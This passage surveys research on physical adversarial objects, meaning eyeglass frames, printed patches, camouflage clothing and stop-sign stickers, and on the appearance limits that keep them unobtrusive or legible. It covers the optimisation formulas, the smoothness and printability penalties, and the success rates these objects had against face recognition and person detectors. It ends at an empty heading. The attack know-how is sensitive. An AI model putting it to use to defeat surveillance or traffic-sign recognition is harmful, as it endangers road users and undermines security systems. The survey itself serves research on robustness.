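# How adversarial objects may look: limits that keep them unobtrusive and legible to people

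## What an appearance constraint is

An appearance constraint limits how an adversarial object may look, so that the object stays unobtrusive or legible to people. An adversarial object is a physical thing, such as a sticker, a pair of glasses or a border around a license plate, whose pattern makes a computer vision system err. The pattern carries an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an image or object computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Because people also see these objects on streets, cars and faces, designers usually limit the pattern's size, position, colours or shapes.

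Researchers first worked on such limits with digital images, which never pass through a printer or a lens, and they usually aimed to make changes that nobody could see. Physical objects rarely meet that aim, so a designer may settle for a pattern that people mistake for dirt or decoration, or merely for one that leaves a sign readable.

### How a perturbation makes a model err

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Anyone with full access to the model's parameters can calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would push the scores towards a wrong label. The attacker changes every pixel accordingly, recalculates and repeats. *Adversarial attacks hidden in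 plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard version, the Basic Iterative Method, which adds or subtracts the same small step at every pixel until the network returns the attacker's label with the desired certainty. In the paper's example, the network classifies an altered photograph of an umbrella as a slug with more than 99% certainty.

Tiny changes can do this because there are so many of them. Take a toy model that multiplies each of 20,000 pixels by a weight of either +w or −w and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 8 levels, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the total by 8w × 20,000 = 160,000w. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 1,131w, less than a hundredth as far. Both versions look like the same faint grain to a person. Real networks are far more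 complicated, but the same reasoning helps explain why a computed change affects them more than random noise does.

Such changes rarely survive in the physical world because the attack depends on thousands of small values reaching the model nearly as computed. A printer reproduces only some of the shades on a screen, and ink spreads. From across a road, the object fills a small patch of the camera's image, so each camera pixel averages over many printed pixels, and small increases and decreases in brightness nearly cancel out. Glare, blur and image compression easily alter brightness by more than 8 levels. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker who keeps to subtle changes has to work hard to make them effective under different lighting, perspective and image size, whereas knocking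 the sign over works in all those conditions without that effort. A faint pattern may still survive a careful close-up photograph, but designers of objects meant for the street tend to use bold changes in a limited area, which people can see.

### The general problem

Most digital attacks solve a minimisation problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the common form: the attacker looks for a change that makes the model fail while a measure of the change's size stays small, and enforces smallness either by clipping the change whenever it grows too large or by adding a penalty for size. For a physical object the problem needs two more parts, a mask and an average over viewing conditions:

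$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\,L\big(f(t(x+m\odot\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\,C\big(x,\;x+m\odot\delta\big)$$

Here x is the picture of the unaltered object, δ is the change, f is the model and y is the answer the attacker wants from it. The attack loss L falls as the model's output approaches y. The appearance cost C rises as the altered object looks worse to people, by whatever standard the designer has picked. The weight λ sets how much C counts relative to L. If λ is very large, the solution is a pattern that people don't notice but that doesn't fool the model either. If λ is zero, appearance has no effect on the solution, so the pattern can be garish.

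The mask m is a grid the same size as the image, with a 0 at every protected pixel and a 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The change at a protected pixel is therefore always 0, no matter how much the attack would gain from altering it. The penalty term only discourages changes, so an optimiser will still make them if the gain is large enough. Masks can also hold values between 0 and 1, as in the strength map used by Göpfert and colleagues, which multiplies each pixel's step by the map's value there.

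The remaining symbol, t, stands for one set of viewing conditions (distance, angle, light level and blur). T is the range of conditions the designer expects, and 𝔼 takes the average over them. No one can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker samples a few random conditions and improves the pattern against those. This method is usually called expectation over transformation. Averaging removes details that help only at one distance and leaves a coarse, high-contrast pattern, so improving the average conflicts with lowering the appearance penalty.

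Nearly all the disagreement is about what C should contain. Designers have used penalties for jagged patterns and for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, but the oldest and most common choice is a simple measure of how much the new image differs from the original.

### Lp norms, and a plate of 20,000 pixels

The usual measures of distance are the Lp norms. For a change δ with values δ₁, δ₂ and so on, one for each pixel,

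$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest change to any pixel, called L∞. By convention, L0 is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much.

Here are three ways to alter a 200-by-100-pixel greyscale picture of a license plate. The first changes every pixel by 8 levels. The second switches 1,000 pixels of the blank background from black to white or the reverse, a change of 255 levels each, and leaves the characters alone. The third changes 20 pixels next to a letter O by 255 levels to form a small tail.

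| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 8 levels | 20,000 | about 1,131 | 8 | The same plate |
| 1,000 background pixels by 255 levels | 1,000 | about 8,064 | 255 | The same plate, with obvious marks |
| 20 pixels beside an O by 255 levels | 20 | about 1,140 | 255 | A different plate, with a Q |

By L2, the marked background is seven times as large a change as either of the other two, though every character on it may stay readable. The faint grain and the new letter are practically equal by L2, though the new letter alters the registration. By L0, the new letter is the smallest change, and by L∞ it is the same size as the marks on the background. None of the norms accounts for where a pixel is or what it belongs to.

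*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that a small norm is a good stand-in for human similarity only if images that look alike are close by the norm and images close by the norm look alike. Earlier work had already shown that the first condition fails, because a slightly rotated or shifted image can look like the original but be far from it by the norm. In one pair of 32-by-32-pixel colour images that look alike, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) repeats this point and adds the converse, that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while changing the image only slightly by the norm.

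Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose the best label for each of 25 small images. One group saw untouched images, another saw images with an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and a third saw images that were a comparable distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the model. In the L0 study, which used handwritten digits, people correctly labelled 95% of the untouched digits and 97% of the ordinary adversarial ones. For the third group, a team member edited digits by hand, changing about 4% of the pixels, slightly fewer than the ordinary attack had changed. Accuracy on those digits fell to 3%, and people were still confident in their answers. The other two studies used photographs of animals and vehicles. At a fixed L2 distance, accuracy was 93% on the originals, 89% on the ordinary adversarial images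 and 57% on the misleading ones. When each pixel could change by at most a tenth of the brightness range, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%.

The studies show only that the norm would not have stopped earlier attack algorithms from producing images that confuse people. Sharif and colleagues stress that those attacks may well have been imperceptible, since the algorithms were not trying to confuse anyone. Another limit is that the images were thumbnails, in which a few pixels make up a large part of a digit. Still, the digit study is the closest example here to a license plate, and its 3% figure is striking.

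Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, objected that people notice a change in a normal-sized picture long before it alters what they would call the object shown. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square, and asked them to increase a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks. If people judged by L2, every kind of change to a given picture would become noticeable at the same L2 size. For the macaw, the median was about 1,049 for an adversarial pattern and about 4,402 for a shift of every pixel towards mid-grey, equivalent to 8 or 9 levels per colour channel.

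One test rules out every Lp norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is to people. Two changes to a cat picture each altered 288 values by the same amount, so they were the same size under every Lp norm, but one scattered the alterations at random and the other put them on the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered dots when the values changed by 62 levels, and the altered eyes at 37. People look at eyes, and presumably also at the characters on a license plate.

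### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is an older tool from image-quality research that compares two images window by window. For matching windows a and b it combines the average brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ_ab:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average of its windows' scores. A score of 1 means the windows are identical, and the lowest possible score is −1.

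Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on what surrounds a change. With the customary constants, brightening a flat grey window from 100 to 108 gives a score of about 0.997. Raising half of its pixels by 8 and lowering the other half by 8 has the same L2 size but scores about 0.48, because the speckle adds structure to a plain surface. The same speckle across a sharp edge, with half the window at 30 and half at 200, scores about 0.996. People likewise notice grain on a blank wall but not in foliage. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) replaced the norm with SSIM when attacking classifiers of digits and small photographs. Their method defeated models trained to resist attack and produced better-looking images than a rival norm-based method.

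SSIM can also disagree with human judgment. Sharif and colleagues found that a picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly moved or turned copy, though people would call the two the same picture. In their examples, SSIM also rated images with a changed identity as closer to the original than noisy copies. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face, while noisy copies of the same originals scored 0.77 and 0.87.

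Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, hands the comparison to a neural network. Both images pass through a network trained to recognise objects, and the measure compares the network's internal responses φ at several layers l and at every position:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi^l_{hw}(x)-\phi^l_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2$$

H and W are the height and width of a layer, and the weights w are fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. LPIPS can therefore capture texture and shape that a sum over pixels misses. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, and Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) warn in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an adversary may fool any learned measure of similarity together with the classifier. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler relative of LPIPS, a plain distance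 between a network's internal representations, and found that neither it nor SSIM fitted their participants' judgments. Of all the measures they tried, the pixel norm with p = 3 came closest. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) continued the search for a substitute, testing fifteen image-fidelity measures on a database of human-rated adversarial images.

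### Imperceptible, inconspicuous, legible

A requirement that something "look similar" can mean several things. A change is imperceptible if people cannot tell the altered thing from the original. It is inconspicuous if people may see it but take it for something ordinary. The content is legible if people can still read or recognise it correctly, whether or not they notice the change.

An imperceptible change is also inconspicuous and legible, but a change can meet either of those two demands without meeting the others. The O with a tail is inconspicuous because a Q looks normal on a plate, but it fails on legibility because people now read the wrong registration. A plate with black-and-white speckle all over its background can be as legible as before but look bizarre.

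Each demand needs its own experiment. To test imperceptibility, researchers show people both versions and ask whether they differ. To test legibility, they ask what the sign or plate reads, which is close to what Sharif and colleagues asked about their digits. Inconspicuousness is harder to test because the observer should have no original to compare and no warning that anything is wrong, and asking "does this look odd?" gives that warning. Researchers often compromise by asking people to rate how natural an object looks. Sharif and colleagues treat inconspicuousness as a separate problem, giving the example of whether airport officers would notice a disguise, and leave it to later work.

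Göpfert and colleagues ran a test of the first kind. They had noticed that the Basic Iterative Method leaves visible patterns in smooth parts of a picture, such as sky. Their variant calculates the local entropy around each pixel, a measure of how varied the nearby grey values are, and uses it to set how strongly to perturb that pixel. In the study they applied a simple cut-off, so the attack changed only the busy parts of the picture. They attacked 80 photographs with both methods and paired each original with itself, with the ordinary attack's version and with the variant's version, which gave 240 pairs. Each of 35 participants saw every pair for 5 seconds and answered "identical" or "different".

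Hiding the changes made them much harder to see, but did not make them imperceptible. People called the ordinary adversarial images identical to the originals less than half the time and the hidden ones more than half the time. The difference between the methods was very large (a Cohen's d of about 2.29, where 0.8 already counts as large). However, one of the paper's own tests contradicts its claim that people did not perceive the hidden attacks as different from the originals. In that test, participants called these pairs identical less often than pairs that really were identical. The study also took place entirely on screens, so it did not test whether the patterns would survive printing.

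On any object with writing, hiding changes from the eye also conflicts with keeping the text legible. On a plate, the busy regions are the edges of the characters, and the smooth region is the blank background. A mask that hides changes would therefore direct them to the characters, which a mask for legibility has to protect.

### The attacker's situation

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the choice among these demands should depend on what the attacker wants, who else is looking, and what those people would do if they noticed. They sort attackers into five categories by what the attacker may do to the input. The strictest requires that people be unable to distinguish the changed input from the original, another requires only that the content survive, and a third lets the attacker present anything that looks like a real input. Of the two loosest, one requires only some payload, such as the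 advertisement in a spam message, and the other requires nothing.

Examples from Gilmer and colleagues show that the limits on an attack's appearance depend on who will see it. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the audience wants the stream to work and will tolerate odd cropping or a large border as long as the fight is watchable. A banned person who walks past a face-recognition camera and a human guard needs a face that looks real to the guard, who has never seen the undisguised one. How much the image differs from an original doesn't matter in either case. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change. Being harder to notice often helped, but attackers who couldn't manage it could usually make a more visible change instead.

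They applied the same reasoning to license plates. A driver might want an altered plate to look normal in case the police stop the car for some other reason. But people can review traffic-camera photographs, and a driver who is wrongly ticketed can contest the ticket, so an error by the automatic plate reader would only lead to a person looking at the picture. They argued that the attacker would do better with cruder methods that also defeat the human reviewer. This argument is persuasive where someone reviews the images, but much weaker for a system that logs passing plates in bulk and shows nobody the pictures.

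Gilmer and colleagues also illustrate the worked example above with a small experiment. The best defence then known for handwritten digits withstood changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a mask to protect every pixel within two pixels of a bright stroke and let the attack change the rest without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the model's accuracy under attack was 0%. The changes were so large by any Lp norm that a limit loose enough to allow them would also have allowed the attack to substitute a picture of another digit.

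### What a norm bound is still good for

Defenders of norms concede most of this. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded attacker highly limited and say it doesn't perfectly match real threats. But they argue that a claim such as "this model withstands any change of up to 8 levels per pixel" has a definite meaning, so another team can try to refute it, and two defences tested under the same limit can be compared. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the one by Gilmer and colleagues, also recommends norms in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) because they are convenient to implement and study. He also shows, however, that under L0, L1 and L2 a digit can be closer to a digit of a different class than to a noisy copy of itself.

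A shared numerical limit has practical uses. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark of defences, relies mainly on norm limits and describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning formally enough to prove guarantees about it, whereas a norm limit allows such proofs. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues look back on the norm limit somewhat fondly because research on language models has no equivalent, but they add that even the toy problem of robustness within a norm limit remains largely unsolved.

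Resistance to tiny changes may not be necessary when an attack has to pass through a camera. Carlini and colleagues reason that a model which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. That is plausible when the attacker can edit the image file, but someone making a sticker cannot set individual pixels in the camera's image. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is too strong in this respect and too weak in others. For physical objects, a norm is mainly useful for recording how much of the surface changed and by how much, and for comparing patterns. It does not measure whether people can still read the surface. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers test this by asking people, alongside whatever metric they use.

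## Eyeglass frames and printed clothing

A face-recognition network takes a photograph of a face and assigns a probability to each person it has learned to recognise. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) put an adversarial perturbation on eyeglass frames because a person in glasses draws no suspicion, whereas heavy makeup, which can also defeat such a network, attracts attention. They wanted an attack that neither people in the room nor anyone watching the camera feed would notice. A shopper who wears the glasses to avoid tracking can also blame the software for failing to recognise her.

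The team studied both dodging, in which the wearer wants the network to identify them as any other person, and impersonation, in which the wearer wants to be identified as one particular person. Impersonation is usually harder.

They first tried altering whole faces in digital photographs. Every attempt worked, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than 13 times as large as the change. So they confined the perturbation to the eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change as much as the attack required. In digital tests, the frames still prevented recognition every time, and attempts to impersonate randomly chosen people succeeded at least 91% of the time.

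### Smooth patterns and printable colours

For the printed frames, the team added two penalties to the attack. The first is total variation, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ:

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Here r_{i,j} is the pattern's value in row i and column j. At each pixel, the formula combines the differences in value between that pixel and the ones below it and to its right. Colour changes gradually across most of a natural image, so a smooth pattern looks more plausible, and cameras also capture it more accurately.

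The penalty can be worked out by hand for a patch of four by four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, ignoring jumps past the edge. On a checkerboard, nine pixels differ from both neighbours and contribute √2 each, and six pixels along the right and bottom edges differ from one neighbour and contribute 1 each, for a total of about 18.7. If the left half is black and the right half white, there are still eight pixels of each colour, but each row has only one jump, so the total is 4. A patch that fades from black to white in three equal steps across each row also scores 4, because each row still rises by 1 overall. The penalty therefore discourages speckle but allows contrast, and an optimiser can keep it low with large blocks of clashing colour.

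The second penalty, the non-printability score, is high for colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

A pixel's score is the product of the distances between its wanted colour p̂ and every colour in P, the set of printable colours, so an exact match with any of them gives zero. A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If a printer could produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0, and a pure white pixel (1.0) would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. To find the real set, the team printed a colour palette, photographed it and reduced more than 10,000 captured colours to 30 representative ones.

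The full problem for impersonating a person c is then

$$\min_r\;\sum_{x\in X}L\big(f(x+r),c\big)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

where X is a set of photographs of the wearer, L is the attack loss and the two κ weights are 0.15 and 0.25. The penalties occupy the place of the appearance cost C in the general problem, but neither compares the pattern with a real pair of glasses. The non-printability score isn't really about onlookers at all, since printers reproduce plenty of loud colours.

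### Three wearers in a windowless room

The first three authors wore the frames themselves. They printed each pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and stuck it to the front of an ordinary pair of glasses. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression, and changed pose slightly. A session produced 30 to 50 photographs. The targets were two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143.

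All three wearers dodged recognition by the larger network in every photograph, and by the smaller one in 100%, 97% and 80% of photographs. Impersonation was less reliable. Four of the six wearer-and-target pairs succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the team required the network to be confident before accepting a match, the two weak pairs failed completely and the other four succeeded in 48% to 100% of photographs.

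The 80% figure required larger frames that covered 10% of the image, because the standard frames never fooled the smaller network when that wearer had them on. He was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses, which probably led the network to associate glasses with him. The paper acknowledges that the larger frames were less inconspicuous, and it leaves testing inconspicuousness on people to later work.

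### Frames that imitate real designs

The same four researchers ran that test three years later. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) describes several rules for ordinary-looking frames that gave disappointing results, such as making the pattern symmetrical or repetitive, which real frames don't have to be. The researchers decided instead to have a network learn from examples what glasses look like.

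Their method extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those pictures from real ones. As each improves, the generator's pictures become more realistic. For real examples, the team collected 26,520 images from web searches, kept the 8,340 that showed glasses on a plain background, and transferred the colours and textures onto one standard frame shape. They also shifted the colours into their printer's range before training, so the generator learned from printable designs.

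The face recogniser is a third network, which stays fixed. At each update the generator receives one direction of change that would make its frames look more real to the discriminator, and another that would make the recogniser err. It follows a weighted average:

$$d=\kappa\,d_{\text{real}}+(1-\kappa)\,d_{\text{fool}}$$

The team set κ to 0.25, which puts three quarters of the weight on fooling the recogniser. They also limited training to one pass through the examples because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

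Three of the authors again wore the frames, and this time they were filmed moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. Averaged over four networks, the new frames prevented recognition in 97% of the images, against 67% for frames made by the 2016 method. Almost all of that improvement came from one wearer, for whom the older frames failed completely against three networks and worked in 36% of images against the fourth. For the other two wearers, the averages were about 95% with the older frames and 99% with the new ones. The success rate for impersonation rose from 31% to about 70%, but the 70% is inflated because the team picked another target at random after a failed attempt, and one wearer tried four targets.

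To test how the designs looked to people, the team recruited 301 participants online and told them that it was developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones, all in the same frame shape, and marked each as real or generated by an algorithm.

| Patterns shown | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| New method, for digital attacks | 49% |
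| New method, for printed frames | 45% |
| 2016 method, for digital attacks | 31% |
| 2016 method with a limit on each pixel's change | 30% |
| 2016 method, for printed frames | 34% |

The pixel limit in the fifth row is an L∞ bound of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the tightest bound that left the attack about as successful as before, but it did not improve the glasses' appearance. A tighter bound of 0.12 cut the success rate of impersonation to 13% or less.

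On average, people could still tell the new frames from real designs. But a wearer needs only one convincing pair, and participants marked the best 14% of the printed designs as real at least 60% of the time. The better half of the real designs reached the same rate. The paper doesn't show that the best-looking pairs were also effective, and the team chose frames for the physical tests by attack strength. Frames for more demanding attacks also looked less real, with the share passing as real falling from 52% for frames that let one person dodge recognition to 38% for frames meant to work for many people.

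### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Clothing offers more room than glasses, and most attacks on it target person detectors, which draw a box around each person in an image and give the box a confidence score. An early example, from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), was a printed 40 by 40 cm square for the wearer's torso. It lowered the detector YOLOv2's average precision on people, a measure of how well it finds them without false alarms, from 100% to 25.5%, according to the comparison in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026).

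The 2019 square is garish. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that smoothness and colour penalties are still customary for such patches. These penalties don't make a patch look like an ordinary shirt print. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) instead searched the images a GAN could generate for one that hid people from a detector. Because the GAN had learned from photographs, its output tended to look like a picture of something recognisable.

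That search required the detector's parameters, but *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) works without them. Its generator draws a picture from a list of about 120 numbers, far fewer than the picture's tens of thousands of pixel values. The method adds small random changes to the list, draws a batch of patches, checks how confidently the detector still finds people, and moves the list towards the changes that worked best. It again penalises total variation, and a second penalty pushes the patch towards a recognisable kind of object. It also limits each number in the list to between −10 and 10, to balance naturalness against attack strength. This norm limit applies to the generator's input, so any pixel can still change freely.

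Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how natural nine patches looked, three from each of three methods, on a scale from 1 to 7. Rescaled to 0–100, the average rating was 72.3 for their own patches, 59.6 for those of Hu and colleagues and 14.6 for those of Thys and colleagues. These scores are not percentages of people who found the patches natural. One patch scored exactly 100 and another exactly 0, which suggests that the scale ran from the worst patch in the set to the best. Scores also varied a lot between individual patches. The three by Hu and colleagues scored 54, 100 and 25, so a different choice of three could easily have reversed the order of the top two methods.

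The same paper compares the strength of the attacks in digital tests, with each patch a quarter of the size of the person's box:

| Detector | No patch | Thys and colleagues (garish) | Hu and colleagues (generated) | Lapid and colleagues (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 8.4 | 16.9 | 23.2 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 25.6 | 36.1 | 28.6 |
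| SSD-L | 72.4 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 37.2 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 57.3 |

The figures are average precision for people, in per cent. Comparing Thys with Hu is the fairest way to measure the effect of a natural look, since both attacks used the detector's parameters. Hu's generated patch was 3 to 11 points less effective than Thys's on the three YOLO detectors, about 8 points more effective on SSD-L and about equally effective on L-DETR. The last column combines the effect of a natural look with the effect of not knowing the parameters, and it reports the best of eight settings. Lapid and colleagues claim to beat the earlier attacks on YOLOv5s and SSD-L, but by their own figures each of those detectors was more vulnerable to one of the two earlier attacks.

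Participants in other surveys also thought generated patches looked better than garish ones, but the surveys' scores can't be combined. In *AdvART* (2023), 20 participants gave that paper's patch 94.45% for naturalness and the one by Hu and colleagues 47.75%. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which draws its patches with a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, participants saw examples of what counted as a naturalistic patch before voting. The examples make the answers more consistent, but they also teach participants the paper's own standard of naturalness, which may favor its patches.

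### Camouflage that covers the whole outfit

A single patch works poorly when the wearer turns away or the camera captures only part of it. Later designs therefore cover whole garments. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces this progression from patches to printed T-shirts to camouflage. An adversarial pattern can easily pass as camouflage because people expect camouflage to consist of irregular blobs.

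*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds the pattern from 76 small square tiles in a fixed set of camouflage colours. The optimiser adjusts the shapes within each tile and chooses which tile goes where. Two penalties keep the joins from showing, one for mismatched edges and one for sudden changes of colour between neighbouring tiles. The palette is a hard limit, like a mask, so the optimiser can't use any other colours.

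Their tests measured how often the detector YOLOv5 missed a simulated person. It missed the person 12.8% of the time even with random, unoptimised camouflage.

| Design | As a patch | Repeated over the whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Garish patch by Thys and colleagues | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Generated patch by Hu and colleagues | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvReal, a recent patch not designed as camouflage | 72.5% | 97.2% |
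| AdvTiles camouflage | – | 97.5% |

Coverage mattered far more than style here. The garish patch did no better than random camouflage until it covered the whole outfit, and at full coverage the best camouflage and the best unconstrained pattern performed equally well. On this evidence, a natural look no longer measurably weakens the attack if the pattern covers the whole outfit instead of a single printed square.

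That conclusion is less secure for detectors newer than YOLOv5, which dates from 2020, and for longer distances. A pattern that Wang and colleagues optimised against YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLO26, released in 2026, 63.2% of the time. Its success against YOLOv8 itself fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, a short distance for a surveillance camera. The team also made real clothes, which evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. But the paper's main text includes no ratings by people, so the claim that the clothes look natural rests on their resemblance to camouflage.

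### An ordinary object with an odd pattern

All these designs assume that people judge an object largely by what kind of object it is. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) states this assumption directly, arguing that an attacker would choose something like a paper, phone or poster because these blend readily into everyday surroundings. The paper does not test this, and its experiments show the patch on a flat screen.

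The 2019 eyeglass study is the most useful evidence because every pair had the same shape and only the pattern varied. Participants marked the 2016 patterns as real roughly half as often as real designs, so the familiar shape was not enough for them to pass as real. However, participants were told to look for artificial patterns, whereas a guard at a door may well find a strange pair of glasses ugly without becoming suspicious.

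People who are looking for a patch usually find a garish one. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) collected 102 answer sheets on whether pictures contained a synthetic patch. Participants reported a patch in 12% of untouched pictures and in 94% and 90% of pictures with two earlier kinds of patch. They reported one in 37% of pictures with the paper's own patch, which was designed to blend in, about three times the rate for untouched pictures.

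Accessories can also make an attack seem subtler than it is. In a digital test against an older face detector, the 2016 team had to change each pixel on the face by about 16 levels on average. They then added accessories, chosen for their colour and contrast from a list that included a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat. The average change needed fell to about 3 levels, but that figure doesn't count the accessories themselves.

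Putting an adversarial pattern on an ordinary object probably hides it best when people expect that kind of object to vary in appearance. T-shirts carry almost any print, so people may find even a garish square ugly rather than suspicious. Glasses vary less, and stop signs hardly vary at all. None of these studies had a wearer walk past people who didn't know about the experiment, so we can only guess how a guard or passer-by would react.

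## Stickers and simulated wear on traffic signs

Drivers have to recognise a traffic sign quickly and from a distance, so road authorities standardise how signs look. The US Federal Highway Administration's national manual, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), requires stop signs, speed limits and other regulatory signs to be visible and legible enough to make drivers comply. The Texas Department of Transportation's manual also requires that people can understand a sign in time to respond to it.

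Drivers can recognise the kind of sign from its shape and colour before they can read it. The legend (its words, numbers or symbols) gives the instruction, and it should be short and in large letters. After dark, most signs depend on retroreflectivity, which means their surface sends headlight beams back towards the car. *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs*, part of the 2003 federal manual, says the purpose is for a sign to show the same shape and a similar colour by day and by night. An altered sign could pass a daytime test but fail at night. Ordinary paper scatters headlight beams in all directions, so a white paper sticker that matches the white lettering at noon would look dark beside it at night.

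People and detectors seem to rely on different features. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw stop signs that lacked one feature or another, then showed the pictures to 100 people and to a detector.

| Missing feature | People saw a stop sign | The detector found a stop sign |
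|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

People did hardly better without the word STOP than with all four features missing, while the detector did better without that word than without any other feature. The detector's figures are high partly because the team optimised the pictures to trigger detection. Even so, the comparison suggests that an attacker may be able to mislead a model without changing the word STOP, the part of the sign that people need most.

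### Stickers that pass for graffiti

The best-known attack on signs uses a few black and white stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) wanted a classifier to label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They chose signs partly because signs are so plain that changes are hard to hide. Cameras rarely capture faint changes, so the team let the changes be visible. An attacker can't control the background behind a sign, so they kept the changes on the sign. To "hide in the human psyche", they made the changes look like graffiti, which is often found on city signs and which most people expect and ignore.

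The mask had to cover places where a change would strongly affect the classifier. To find them, the team first let the perturbation spread over the whole sign while penalising its L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all pixels. For example, an attacker may need to raise a score by 30, where each level of change adds 3 at pixel A and 1 at pixel B. Changing only A, by 10 levels, has an L1 size of 10. Changing A by 9 levels and B by 3 also raises the score by 30 but has an L1 size of 12. Under L2, the change to both pixels is slightly smaller, at about 9.5 against 10. The L1 penalty therefore concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive.

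The team placed a graffiti-shaped mask where the changes had gathered and computed the pattern again with an L2 penalty. The code for finding these positions is not public, so *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused the published positions.

The final calculation is the general one for physical objects, and its appearance penalty consists of the size of the change and the non-printability score from the eyeglass study. To cover different viewing conditions, the team used real photographs of signs at various distances, angles and light levels, and artificially cropped and brightened versions.

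The calculation includes no requirement to keep the sign's legend legible. For a right-turn sign, the team placed the mask only over the arrow, whereas a mask meant to preserve legibility would have left the arrow out. They kept the change subtle by giving its size more weight in the calculation, which produced a faded arrow.

### What the stationary and drive-by tests found

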